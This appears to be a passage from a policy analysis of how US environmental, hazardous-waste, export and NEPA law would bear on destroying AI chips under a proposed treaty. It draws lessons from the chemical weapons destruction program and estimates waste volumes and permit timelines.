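One reading of this history is that opponents had little effect. Federal judges refused every request to stop the work, and official explanations of the delay seldom mention lawsuits. In 1990 GAO cited strict environmental regulation at the Tooele plant, budget cuts and slow testing at Johnston Atoll. When the United States asked its treaty partners for more time, its ambassador, Eric Javits, cited difficulties with building plants, getting permits, and addressing safety and environmental concerns.

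That reading is right about the injunctions, but the lawsuits were only part of the opponents' campaign. GAO testified in 1995 that public opposition had lengthened environmental reviews and forced the Army to delay plans for building and running incinerators. Two years later, Hinton told Congress that the cost and schedule depended largely on how far states and communities agreed with the disposal method. Williams, on the opponents' side, gave a similar account in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, where he said the main challenge had been "convincing the military to abandon their selected technology".

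The restrictions on moving the weapons may have mattered as much as the turn to alternatives. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Begins Final CW Destruction*, the Army originally planned three central plants. Congress barred shipments of chemical weapons to Blue Grass in legislation for fiscal year 1987, and in 1988 the Army decided to destroy each stockpile where it was because it considered transport more dangerous. Congress later banned transport between sites and, for a time, even studies of it. The number of plants grew from three to nine, and each needed its own environmental approvals, construction and trained staff. Without the decision to destroy the weapons on site, much of the work that permits later slowed would not have existed.

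Safety experts also worried about transport, so it would be wrong to credit the decision to activists alone. The lawsuits' indirect effect is even harder to measure. The Chemical Weapons Working Group sued over the incinerators and pressed for alternatives, and the lawsuits may have helped it by producing evidence and publicity. But no official seems to have said that a lawsuit changed a vote in Congress or a regulator's decision.

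On balance, the evidence suggests that opponents ran a broad campaign in which lawsuits were one of the less effective tools. The drafters of a chip destruction statute could therefore protect the work from lawsuits and permits and still face opponents in Congress. A waiver of environmental law in 1985 would not have prevented the transport ban or the spending ban at Pueblo and Blue Grass, because Congress imposed both.

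### Did public involvement save time?

If opposition slowed the program, consulting people earlier might have sped it up. The best evidence comes from Aberdeen and Newport, where the Army began developing alternatives to incineration in 1994. According to Hinton, the National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the Army had successfully involved the state and the public in this work, and that its success showed how important public involvement was to a program's progress.

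Aberdeen's record partly supports the council. Under the 1998 schedule, it was supposed to start destroying agent in January 2004, but it started nine months early, in April 2003. Anniston and Umatilla were supposed to start their incinerators in early 2002, but Anniston started about a year and a half late and Umatilla more than two years late.

But Aberdeen's early start had other causes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials worried about terrorists reaching the stockpile, and Aberdeen kept its mustard outdoors with limited protection. In 2002 the Defense Department approved a faster process for Aberdeen and Newport. The Army expected it to cut the work from 20 months to six at Aberdeen and seven at Newport. Together with other changes, such as sending liquid waste elsewhere for treatment, the Army expected this to move Aberdeen's finish from 2008 to 2003 and Newport's from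 2009 to 2004. Both sites were also technically easier than the others, because each held a single agent in bulk.

Neither site met its new date. The Army had hoped to process 12 containers a day at Aberdeen but at first managed no more than two, because more of the mustard had hardened inside them than engineers expected. After two months, it had begun work on 57 of the site's 1,815 containers. Construction problems delayed Newport, which was still destroying VX in 2007. The faster plan also created opponents in Ohio, where the Army planned to send Newport's waste. Residents there had not been part of the earlier discussions in Indiana.

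Public involvement probably helped Aberdeen, because a state and community that had accepted the method had less reason to fight a change of schedule. But it does not guarantee speed. Blue Grass finished last even though people there reached agreement. Williams recalled that the atmosphere at Blue Grass was tense at first but that people began to work together after many meetings.

### Programs under other legal conditions

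If state permits were the main obstacle, a program without them should have gone much faster. Three other disarmament programs give a rough test.

| Program | Environmental law | Amount | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston Atoll, 1990–2000 | Federal law under EPA, with no state regulator | 2,031 tons of agent, in munitions and bulk containers | Just over 10 years |
| Syrian chemicals on the *Cape Ray*, 2014 | No US state had authority at sea; Finland and Germany regulated treatment of the waste | About 600 metric tons, all in bulk | About six weeks |
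| US Pershing missiles, 1988–1991 | US law, in Texas and Colorado | About 400 missiles | Under three years |

Johnston Atoll is the closest comparison because it used the same technology. The Army still needed permits there, but EPA issued them directly, and there were no nearby towns to protect or evacuate. GAO noted that the Army had a temporary authorization to start burning early, but the plant still took more than ten years to destroy 6 percent of the stockpile. Environment Hawaii's *Over Budget and Behind Schedule, JACADS' Cost Now Exceeds $1 Billion* (1997) reported that the plant's cost had passed $1 billion by March 1997.

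Tooele worked faster than Johnston Atoll, even though it operated under a state permit. The Army had destroyed about 26 percent of the stockpile by June 2003. Subtracting Johnston Atoll's share and the small amount from Aberdeen leaves about 6,100 tons for Tooele, or roughly 900 tons a year since August 1996, including its long shutdown. Johnston Atoll averaged about 195 tons a year. The comparison favors Tooele because a lot of its agent was in large containers and because engineers had already found faults on the atoll. Still, it suggests that the lack of a state regulator did little to speed up the Johnston Atoll plant, where machinery kept failing.

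The Syrian program looks like better evidence that avoiding permits saves time. In 2013 Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Kesling (2013), in *Lessons From Destruction of U.S. Chemical Weapons*, wrote that the American experience suggested the work could be complicated and lengthy. No country would take the most dangerous chemicals for destruction on land; Albania refused after public protests. The United States therefore installed two neutralization units on a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, and destroyed the chemicals in the Mediterranean between early July and mid-August 2014.

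Working at sea avoided the need for a state permit and a host community, but the chemicals were also much easier to destroy than most of the American stockpile. Nearly all of the 600 tons was an ingredient of sarin, about 20 tons was mustard, and none of it was inside a rocket or shell. The Army already knew the chemistry from its own neutralization work, and it had built the first portable unit in 2013, before Syria agreed to disarm. The crew also did not have to finish treating the waste, which went to plants in Finland and Germany that could already handle it. The longest delay was political, as the ship left the United States in January and waited months for Syria to hand over the last of its chemicals.

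Weapons destruction could go quickly inside the United States, as it did with the Pershing missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of missiles within three years of its entry into force in June 1988. The Army destroyed its Pershings between September 1988 and May 1991, mostly by strapping down the rocket motors, burning them and crushing the empty cases. The work took place in Texas and at Pueblo, the same depot where destroying the mustard agent took until 2023.

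The INF Treaty did not exempt missile destruction from US environmental law. It is less clear which state approvals the Army needed for the burns, so the case is not evidence of how quickly regulators acted. The speed has good practical explanations. The Army removed the nuclear warheads first, leaving a few hundred ordinary rocket motors that it could burn at existing sites without building a new plant. The treaty specified the methods in advance, and each country could watch the other destroy its missiles, which gave both a reason to keep going. Chip destruction would have most of these advantages if existing shredding plants could do it, though there could be millions of chips instead of a few hundred missiles.

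## Which waste laws apply to destroyed AI chips

Under current federal rules, a plant that shredded AI chips and sent the pieces to a smelter would probably not need a hazardous-waste permit. If it buried the pieces instead, it might need one, depending on how much lead they released in a laboratory test. The federal exemptions for electronic scrap apply only to material on its way to recycling, and the draft treaty's ban on salvaging components could interfere with that recycling.

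### What a destruction order would cover

The treaty by Scher and colleagues defines an AI chip as a specialized integrated circuit designed mainly for AI computation. It places power supplies, cooling equipment and network equipment in a broader category, AI hardware. Article V's paragraph on destruction refers only to chips, so a chip destruction statute modeled on it could apparently leave the rest of each server intact.

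The chips come attached to other hardware, however. An AI chip, or accelerator, usually combines a large piece of silicon and several stacks of memory in one package, which sits on a circuit board under a metal heat sink. A server often holds eight of these assemblies, along with ordinary processors, storage drives, fans and power supplies. Most servers also have a small battery that keeps the clock running, and liquid-cooled ones contain coolant that workers would have to drain.

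The best public data on what AI chips are made of come from the A100, an Nvidia accelerator released in 2020. *More than Carbon* (2025) describes taking one apart and chemically analyzing each group of components. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025) reports 32 elements, mostly copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel by weight. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which estimates the materials used for a set of Portuguese language models, says copper ranks first mainly because of the heat sink. By its figures, copper makes up about 94 percent of the combined weight of those five elements.

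*From FLOPs to Footprints* also puts the share of heavy metals at about 90 percent. This is less serious legally than it sounds, because the figure evidently includes copper and iron, and the federal test for toxic waste has no limit for either.

The rest of a server is mostly ordinary metal. *Expert Assessment* (2025) estimates that a standard rack server weighs about 15.8 kilograms, including about 12.3 kilograms of iron and iron alloys. AI servers are much heavier, but their cases and frames are just as easy to recycle.

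### Shredding, milling and smelting

A shredder tears circuit boards into pieces, often about a centimeter across. Silicon is brittle, and nobody could restore a processor broken into fragments. The residue is a mix of metal, plastic, glass fiber and silicon, along with dust that the plant has to capture.

Milling grinds the pieces into grains or powder. Inspectors might prefer it for the memory, since a small part could pass through a coarse shredder whole. But the finer residue is harder to contain and, in at least one state, more likely to count as hazardous waste.

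Smelting destroys the whole chip. In a copper smelter, the plastics burn, the molten copper collects gold, silver and palladium, and most of the rest forms a glassy slag. Filters catch dust from the exhaust. This dust can contain lead, which is one reason smelters need air permits.

A destruction program could combine these methods, as recyclers already do. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) reports that Google collects the large aluminum, steel and copper parts as scrap. Refiners recover silver, gold, palladium and platinum from the shredded boards as by-products of purifying copper with an electric current.

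### When a surrendered chip becomes waste

RCRA's hazardous-waste rules apply only to "solid waste", which federal regulations (eCFR) define as discarded material. Abandoning a material counts as discarding it, and so does recycling it in certain ways. Abandonment includes storing or treating a material before dumping or burning it.

An accelerator that still runs permitted programs in a monitored data center is therefore not waste. It probably becomes waste when its owner sets it aside for shredding and burial, even if it then sits on a shelf for a year. Under Article V, it would still count as a functional chip, so the operator would have to satisfy both the inspectors and the waste regulator.

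Working chips fit some of the legal categories badly. The regulations define a "spent material" as one that has become too contaminated through use to serve its purpose without processing, which does not describe a working chip. Scrap metal is a better match, because its definition covers metal pieces joined with bolts or solder that can be recycled when "worn or superfluous", and a chip that nobody may legally use is superfluous.

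Unsold chips may face looser waste rules. *CRTs and circuit boards*, a guide from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, classes whole unused boards as commercial products outside the hazardous-waste rules. That status would be hard to keep if the owner threw the boards away.

### Lead and the leaching test

A discarded chip is hazardous if EPA has listed it by name or source, or if it has one of four characteristics: ignitability, corrosivity, reactivity or toxicity. No EPA list covers computer chips as such, so toxicity matters most. To test for toxicity, a laboratory breaks the waste into pieces smaller than 9.5 millimeters, tumbles them for about 18 hours in a weak acid that simulates landfill liquid, and measures the metals that dissolve. The acid weighs 20 times as much as the waste. The limit for lead is 5 milligrams per liter.

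Because the test uses 20 liters of acid for each kilogram of waste, the total lead content sets an upper bound on the result:

highest possible result (mg/L) = lead content (mg/kg) ÷ 20

A product with less than 100 milligrams of lead per kilogram (0.01 percent) therefore cannot fail, and one with more may still pass because some of the lead usually stays in the solid.

Tests at Sandia National Laboratories come closest to what a chip destruction program would face. Sandia had to dispose of classified electronics and did not know whether they were hazardous waste. *Sampling and Analysis of Cyber Media* (Stockham, 2015) describes how staff shredded unclassified devices of the same types and sent two samples of each to an outside laboratory. The table gives some of the results.

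| Device | Lead in the two samples (mg/L) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 0.04 and 0.05 | Pass |
| Desktop hard drives | 3.52 and 2.25 | Pass |
| Personal digital assistants | 9.05 and 6.69 | Fail |
| Memory boards | 52.1 and 33.7 | Fail |
| Flash drives | 105 and 106 | Fail |

No other metal the laboratory measured exceeded its toxicity limit. Stockham suggested that the small devices failed because circuit board made up so much of their weight. If so, whether an accelerator passes could depend on how a plant dismantles it. If a lead-free heat sink made up two-thirds of the assembly's weight, removing it would triple the concentration of lead in what remained, so an accelerator that passed with its heat sink might fail without it.

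The Sandia results probably overstate the problem for current chips. Many of the devices that staff sampled in January 2014 were already old. The European Union began restricting lead in electronics in 2006, and manufacturers that sell worldwide have largely removed it from their solder. Most types of electronic device made since about 2008 pass the test easily. Even before that, EPA's *RCRA Regulation of CRTs and Other Computer Electronics* stated that the agency had no data suggesting that computer processing units were generally hazardous.

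Modern accelerators would therefore probably pass, but no one appears to have published a leaching test of one. Whoever generates the waste must determine whether it is hazardous. An agency could do much of this work before a destruction deadline began to run by testing each common model once. It could also start from the manufacturers' records. According to NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, the company gathered composition data and other information from suppliers for components that make up over 92 percent of the weight of the HGX H100, the board that holds eight H100 accelerators.

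Batteries are a clearer case. EPA considers most waste lithium-ion batteries likely to be ignitable and reactive, and recommends handling them as "universal waste", a category with simpler rules for common hazardous items. Workers would have to remove the batteries before shredding anyway.

### The recycling exemptions

If some chips did fail the lead test, recycling could still exempt them from hazardous-waste rules, depending on the form of the material.

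| Material | Federal treatment if recycled | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole used circuit boards | Exempt as scrap metal, 40 CFR 261.6(a)(3)(ii) | The owner sends them for reuse or recovery |
| Shredded circuit boards | Not solid waste, 40 CFR 261.4(a)(14) | Secure containers; no mercury switches or relays, and no nickel-cadmium or lithium batteries |
| Shredded heat sinks and steel cases | Not solid waste, 40 CFR 261.4(a)(13) | The metal goes to recycling |

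The rules on batteries differ between whole and shredded boards. In a letter to an electronics trade group about the agency's 1997 rule, EPA agreed that owners could still ship whole boards with minor batteries or mercury switches as scrap metal if they packaged the boards protectively and sent them for reuse or recovery. The industry had argued that trained workers at the processing plant were better placed to remove those parts. A destruction program could therefore ship whole boards to a central plant and remove the batteries there, but it would have to remove them before shredding the boards.

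An operator that claims one of these exemptions must be able to prove that it qualifies. The regulations require a known market or use for the material, documents such as contracts, and the equipment to do the recycling. If the recycling is a sham, the material counts as discarded. A checklist from EPA (2024) includes a description of the recycled product and where the operator sells or uses it. An earlier version from EPA (2023) covers the exemptions one by one, including those for scrap metal.

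Recyclers also cannot hold material indefinitely. Under the rule on "speculative accumulation", an operator must show that the material can feasibly be recycled, and each calendar year it must recycle or send on at least 75 percent of what it held at the start of the year. A site that began the year with 10,000 tonnes of boards set aside for recycling would have to move 7,500 tonnes that year. If it spent the whole year waiting for the technical body to approve a method, the boards could lose their exemption even though nobody had decided to dump them.

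Two broader exclusions cover hazardous materials that a company reclaims itself or transfers to a reclaimer. Shredded boards that fail the conditions of their own exclusion would probably not qualify for either, because neither covers materials that already have specific conditions. Separate rules for waste containing precious metals might help.

Despite these exemptions, the regulations preserve EPA's power under section 7003 of RCRA to respond to an imminent hazard, even from material that the other rules do not treat as waste.

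### When shredding needs a permit

RCRA's definition of treatment includes changing the physical character of a hazardous waste to recover material from it or reduce its volume, so it covers shredding such waste. A plant that treats hazardous waste generally needs a permit, with some exceptions for businesses that treat their own waste on site for short periods. The regulations also exempt most recycling processes. Whether a plant needs a permit to shred chips therefore depends on whether the chips are hazardous under the leaching test and on where the pieces go afterward.

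| Route | Chips pass the lead test | Chips fail the lead test |
|---|---|---|
| Shredding, then smelting for metal | No hazardous-waste permit | No hazardous-waste permit if the operator meets the recycling conditions |
| Shredding, then landfill | No hazardous-waste permit | Shredding plant generally needs a permit |
| Long storage with no recycler | No hazardous-waste permit | Storage site probably needs a permit |

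Only two of the six combinations would require the kind of permit the Army needed at Tooele, and even then a shredder would not need a trial burn.

Federal rules regulate hazardous waste burned in industrial furnaces, but they would not apply to smelting shredded boards that meet the recycling conditions, because those boards do not count as waste. The recovered copper would be a product, while the smelter's slag and dust would need their own assessment.

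### The salvage ban

The salvage ban's effect under US waste law depends on what counts as a component. Under a narrow reading, the ban covers only reusable parts, such as memory stacks, and the operator could still sell copper recovered by a smelter. Under a broad reading, nobody could recover anything of value, so the plant would have no product to sell, could not claim to be recycling, and would lose the recycling exemptions.

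The narrow reading fits the treaty's purpose better, since refined copper cannot run an AI program. But the drafters had reason to be careful about recyclers. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025 and is worth far less as metal, so a recycler that received working AI chips would have a strong motive to sell some and report them as scrap.

Supervised metal recovery would deal with that risk. Inspectors would record the chips' serial numbers and watch them being shredded, and only the fragments would go to the smelter. The technical body could authorize this in the annex on destruction methods.

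The annex would also have to specify when the technical body issues the destruction certificate. If the body issued it after shredding, the fragments could travel as ordinary scrap. If it waited until after smelting, the fragments would still count as chips, and each shipment would need the body's advance approval. Shredded boards would build up at the plant while approval was pending, which could make the 75 percent rule harder to meet.

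Landfilling would be simpler to supervise because the material would go to one place and stay there, but it would lose the exemptions. EPA's *New International Requirements for Electrical and Electronic Waste* explains that electronic waste sent for disposal counts as hazardous if it has any of the four characteristics. This would make little difference for chips that passed the lead test, but landfilling chips that failed could add a permit process to a program that did not otherwise need one.

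EPA already has a rule to prevent the reuse of defective airbags under recall, which can explode dangerously. The regulations classify putting them back into vehicles as sham recycling. Businesses that remove airbags can avoid most hazardous-waste rules if they hold no more than 250, for no more than 180 days, and label the containers "Do Not Reuse". They must send the airbags directly to an approved facility, where the full rules apply, and keep records of each shipment for three years. A similar rule for chips could make collection easier while preserving a ban on reuse, though the quantity limit would have to be much higher.

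### The 1997 rule on munitions

EPA has also dealt with the problem of deciding when stored weapons become waste. In February 1997 it issued a special rule for military munitions, which remains in force according to the eCFR's *Applicability* section. As the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has it, an unused munition becomes solid waste when any of the following happens:

- someone abandons it by disposing of it, burning it, or treating it before disposal
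- someone removes it from storage for one of those purposes
- it is too damaged to repair and nobody can reasonably recycle it
- an authorized military official declares it waste

A munition does not become waste when the military repairs, reuses, disassembles or recycles it, except in a few cases such as burning it for energy. Destroying it for disposal does make it waste, so the recycling conflict has a partial precedent here too.

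A chip rule on this model would mainly help with storage. Accelerators could stay in a declared facility for years without anyone having to decide whether they were already waste. They would legally become waste when workers removed them for disposal. The provision on damage would need rewriting, because a cracked shell can leak or explode, but a broken accelerator in storage is no more dangerous than a working one.

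The National Academies' *Alternatives for the Demilitarization of Conventional Munitions* (2019) explains that the military still generally needs a RCRA permit, the main permit, to treat or destroy waste munitions, and that the rule mainly affects the timing and the paperwork for shipments. The special storage conditions in the eCFR's *Standards applicable to the storage of solid waste military munitions* are for non-chemical munitions, so the rule helped the chemical weapons program less than its name suggests.

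Not all states adopted it, either. Of the seven states with depots that the National Academies considered, all but Utah had equivalent rules in 2019. Some states might also not adopt a federal rule that delayed when chips became waste, unless Congress made it binding on them.

### State electronic-waste laws

About half the states have electronic-waste statutes, but these laws would rarely apply to AI servers. Most of them make manufacturers pay for collecting televisions, monitors and computers from households, and sometimes from schools and small businesses. Texas and Virginia, which have many large data centers, limit their programs to computer equipment bought mainly for personal or home-business use. New York's broader law covers small-scale servers and bars businesses from putting covered equipment in the trash, but an eight-accelerator machine probably would not count as small-scale.

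State hazardous-waste law matters more, especially California's. California applies its own tests in addition to the federal one, and they cover metals that the federal test does not. Waste can be hazardous under state law if it contains more than 2,500 milligrams of copper per kilogram, or 0.25 percent. An accelerator with its heat sink contains far more than that.

For pure metals, California applies this limit only if they are powdered, finely divided or easily crumbled. A solid copper heat sink would not exceed the limit because of its copper, but the powder from milling it might. If a treaty body required very fine milling to ensure the chips were destroyed, it could therefore make a non-hazardous material hazardous under California law.

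California also treats many discarded electronic devices as universal waste, regardless of who owned them. Businesses that dismantle or shred them have to notify the state and meet its standards. Other states may require a solid-waste permit for a processing plant even if nothing in it is hazardous. An agency would benefit from comparing these rules before choosing a site, since the same shredder could need very different approvals in neighboring states.

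### Shipping chips and scrap abroad

The United States has few smelters equipped for circuit boards, and recyclers have long sent boards abroad. This became harder on January 1, 2025, when the *E-waste Amendments* to the Basel Convention, the main treaty on international waste shipments, took effect. An exporter now needs written consent from the importing country and from every country the shipment passes through. The requirement covers whole equipment, components and shredded fragments, and for the first time it applies to non-hazardous electronic waste.

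The United States is not a party to the convention. It signed, and the Senate consented, but Congress never passed the law needed to carry it out (Beveridge & Diamond, *Importing Critical Minerals for Recycling*, 2025). The rules still affect American exporters because parties may not trade in covered waste with a non-party unless the two sides have a separate agreement that meets the convention's standards.

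The most useful such agreement is among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD (2024) describes its system as a framework for trade with members that have not joined the convention. Resource Recycling reported that American circuit boards could still go to smelters in Japan or Belgium if those countries consented, but probably not to Southeast Asia. RCRA does not regulate exports of non-hazardous electronic waste, so an American exporter would have to work directly with the foreign importer and authorities.

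These rules could also affect chips coming into the United States. The convention's definition of waste includes objects that national law requires someone to dispose of. If another country ordered its accelerators destroyed, they could become waste under the convention even if they still worked. China is a party to the convention but not a member of the OECD, so it could not send such chips to an American plant without a new agreement. An existing agreement with Malaysia lets the United States import hazardous waste from there but not export it there. EPA describes that agreement as covering hazardous electronic waste, so non-hazardous chips may have no clear route.

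An AI treaty could solve this by including terms for waste shipments that satisfy the Basel Convention. Otherwise each country might have to destroy its own chips, or at least shred them at home and send the fragments to a smelter in a country that will accept them.

### The weight of one million accelerators

The DGX H100, Nvidia's own eight-accelerator server, weighs about 130 kilograms, more than eight times as much as a standard rack server. One million accelerators would fill 125,000 of these machines:

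1,000,000 ÷ 8 × 130 kg = 16,250,000 kg, or 16,250 tonnes

Servers holding one million accelerators would weigh about 18,000 short tons. That is more than half the weight of all the chemical agent in the US stockpile, but it is small for the recycling industry. EPA estimated that Americans discarded about 2.7 million short tons of consumer electronics in 2018 and recycled a little over 1 million, so the servers would equal less than 2 percent of the amount recycled. Worldwide, people generated 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, of which 22.3 percent went to documented recycling, according to *E-Waste-Bench* (2026). The servers would equal about 0.1 percent of that recycled amount.

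The total weight is proportional to the number of chips, which is uncertain because public estimates of the world's AI hardware usually measure computing power instead. Ten million accelerators, including similar servers to house them, would weigh 162,500 tonnes, roughly 17 percent of the consumer electronics Americans recycled in 2018. Destroying that many within a year could strain the recycling industry, particularly the few smelters that take circuit boards.

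Destroying only the chips would create considerably less waste than destroying whole servers. Even if each accelerator weighed 5 kilograms with its board and heat sink, a million of them would weigh 5,000 tonnes, and owners could reuse or recycle the rest of each server. Servers for generative AI may add 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030, and *E-Waste-Bench* cites research finding that reusing their modules could avoid 42 percent of the projected total. A ban on reusing accelerators would prevent part of that reduction.

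The number of chips may be harder to manage than their weight. To destroy a million accelerators in 250 working days, a program would have to process 65 tonnes a day, which is ordinary work for industrial shredders. But it would also have to match 4,000 serial numbers a day and record each accelerator's destruction under supervision.

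## Environmental review, air permits and siting for a chip destruction site

Plants that already recycle electronics could probably shred AI chips with few new approvals. A new federal destruction plant would probably need a short environmental review, a state air permit and a stormwater permit. Together, these might take about a year. New data centers to hold chips until they are destroyed would be the hardest to approve, mainly because of their generators and, on private land, local zoning.

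NEPA lawsuits threaten a chip destruction program much less since President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law bars courts from halting a project solely because the agency's environmental review was flawed.

### Three kinds of site

An existing recycler has its building, zoning and permits, so it would mainly have to check that those permits cover the chips' materials and tonnage. A new federal plant would make more sense if inspectors wanted a site used only for destroying chips, as section 1412 required for chemical weapons.

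A third kind of site would hold chips until the government was ready to destroy them. Most large data centers could store their own chips. According to the notes at If Anyone Builds It, governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks but might have to build more capacity before they could gather the smaller clusters. The notes also suggest staged deadlines, such as ten days for data centers with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s and another 30 days for those above 10,000. No new building could get its permits that fast, so the early stages would have to use existing buildings.

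The table lists the main approvals for each kind of site. Where no law sets a time limit, the durations are rough and vary by state.

| Approval | Existing recycler | New federal plant | New data center for holding chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA review | Perhaps none | Probably an assessment, with a one-year limit | Assessment (one year) or full EIS (two years) if the federal government builds or controls it |
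| Air permit | Already held; a change could take weeks or months | State permit for a small source, several months | The same, or up to a year after a complete application for a major source |
| Stormwater permit | Already held | Standard permit, a few weeks | Standard permit, a few weeks; longer if the site has wetlands |
| Zoning | Already settled | None on federal land | Months to more than a year on private land |
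| State solid-waste permit | Already held if the state requires one | Depends on the state | Probably none while the chips are not waste |

Agencies can process most of these at the same time, so the total wait should be closer to the longest single wait than to all the waits added together.

### When an order to destroy chips would need NEPA review

NEPA has three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally does no significant harm, and it requires little paperwork. An environmental assessment is a short study for an action whose effects are probably minor or are unknown. Only an action with foreseeable significant effects requires an EIS. A shredder with dust filters in an industrial building would probably need an assessment at most.

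U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) exempts a "nondiscretionary action" from environmental review if the agency has no authority to consider environmental factors in deciding whether to take it. A review would serve no purpose because the agency could not use it to improve its decision. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). The president had decided to let Mexican trucks into the country, and the federal truck-safety agency had no power to keep them out, so it did not have to study their exhaust.

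If Congress ordered an agency to destroy every surrendered chip of certain models by a fixed date, the agency would not have to study whether to destroy them, because it would have no choice. But unless the statute also named the sites and the method, the agency would have to choose them. It would probably still have to review those choices, because environmental information could improve them. The Army had a similar choice of method after 1985 and prepared impact statements.

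If the treaty's technical body approved only shredding, and US law limited the agency to approved methods, the agency would still have to choose a site, but it could argue that it had no power to choose another method and so had no alternative methods to compare in its environmental review.

A very short deadline might also excuse an agency from a NEPA study, because NEPA does not require a study that would clearly and fundamentally conflict with another law. In *Flint Ridge Development Co. v. Scenic Rivers Association* (1976), a federal housing agency had only 30 days to act on land developers' disclosure filings. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to prepare an EIS because it could not do so in that time. The draft treaty's 120-day deadline for gathering chips might create such a conflict, but a destruction deadline several years away almost certainly would not.

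NEPA might not apply if private companies did the work. It covers only "major Federal actions", which since 2023 has meant actions under substantial federal control and responsibility. If chip owners had to hire a recycler they chose themselves, and federal officials only checked that the chips had been destroyed, the shredding might not count as a major federal action. A federal contract that paid for the work and specified how to do it would make review more likely, though a categorical exclusion might cover the work.

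### Deadlines, page limits and *Seven County*

An environmental impact statement (EIS) took 4.5 years on average, according to a White House analysis cited by the R Street Institute (2021). In 2023 Congress limited an EIS to two years and an environmental assessment to one. It also limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, and an assessment to 75, not counting citations and appendices.

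An agency that cannot meet one of these deadlines may, after consulting the applicant, extend it by as much time as the study needs. If the agency misses a deadline, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new one, normally within 90 days. At a federal destruction plant, the agency would be its own sponsor, so probably nobody could use this remedy to make the agency finish sooner.

An agency's own NEPA procedures have mattered more since 2025, when the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had guided reviews across the government since 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, the council left each agency to decide how to carry out the statute, and agencies have updated their approaches to varying degrees. An agency created to carry out an AI treaty would start without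 procedures or categorical exclusions of its own. But NEPA lets agencies adopt each other's exclusions, so it could look for one that covers equipment disposal or recycling.

The Supreme Court narrowed what an environmental review has to cover in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 on May 29, 2025. The case concerned a planned 88-mile crude oil railroad in Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had faulted the federal railroad regulator for not fully studying the effects of more drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the lower court should have given the agency substantial deference, and that NEPA did not require the agency to study projects separate from the railroad in time and place. The Court described NEPA as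 "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025).

Under this ruling, a review of a shredding plant would probably not have to cover pollution from a distant smelter that bought the scrap. If the government built a smelter as part of the same project, the review would have to cover that smelter's pollution too. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, the Court also recognized that a judge does not always have to cancel a project's approval while the agency corrects a flawed review.

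The review would also have to consider the harm from doing nothing, which for the Army meant leaking rockets. With chips, the harm would depend on whether they were still running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them at full load would use about 700 megawatts, not counting cooling, and destroying them would reduce pollution from power plants. If the chips were already switched off in storage, the environmental case for destroying them would be weak.

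### The December 2026 permitting law

BAAJA goes well beyond *Seven County*. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main changes for NEPA lawsuits:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, instead of up to six years.
- They can sue only over issues they raised in the agency's comment period, and only if they allege direct harm. The rule on comments applies to projects whose comment period falls after December 3, 2026.
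- Cases go directly to the federal appeals court for the region where the project is.
- A court that finds a flaw can only send the review back, and the project may proceed in the meantime.
- A possible NEPA violation is no longer enough for a preliminary injunction.

Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

The same article cites a Breakthrough Institute review of 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. That figure may overstate the time lost, because work can continue during a case, as it did for years at Tooele.

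The Institute for Progress, which supported the bill, called it potentially the most ambitious effort to speed up infrastructure permitting in modern American history in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that NEPA would be almost impossible to enforce without meaningful court remedies. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing the October version, Bookbinder (2026) predicted that agencies would put minimal effort into reviews because a bad review would no longer endanger the project.

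Bookbinder's prediction is plausible, though he acknowledged that the practical change was smaller than it looked. Judges were already reluctant to cancel permits over poor reviews, since the agency would probably reach the same decision again. For a chip program, the greater risk may be political. An agency that published a careless study of lead dust would keep its approval but could lose the trust of the town around the plant. Loss of trust delayed the chemical weapons program more than any court ruling did.

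The October bill also included unusual penalties for agencies that missed a deadline. Senior career officials would have to spend at least half their workweek fixing the problem, and the agency's head could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency finished. The secretary of defense was exempt from the travel limit, so it would not have applied if the Defense Department ran chip destruction. These terms probably survived a 494-page amendment in November. Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues' *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter from environmental law professors, said the amendment had left the bill "essentially intact".

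### Dust, smelters and backup generators

Under the Clean Air Act, most kinds of new plant in areas with clean air count as major sources of pollution if they could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The threshold is 100 tons for certain industries, including copper smelters, and can be lower in areas with dirty air. A major source needs a detailed permit before construction, and the regulator has a year to decide once the application is complete. Smaller sources usually need a simpler state permit.

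A chip shredder would almost certainly be a small source if it had good filters. A million accelerators, shredded together with their servers, would weigh about 16,250 tonnes. If 1 percent of that became airborne dust and filters caught 99 percent of the dust, the plant would release:

16,250 tonnes × 0.01 × 0.01 = about 1.6 tonnes

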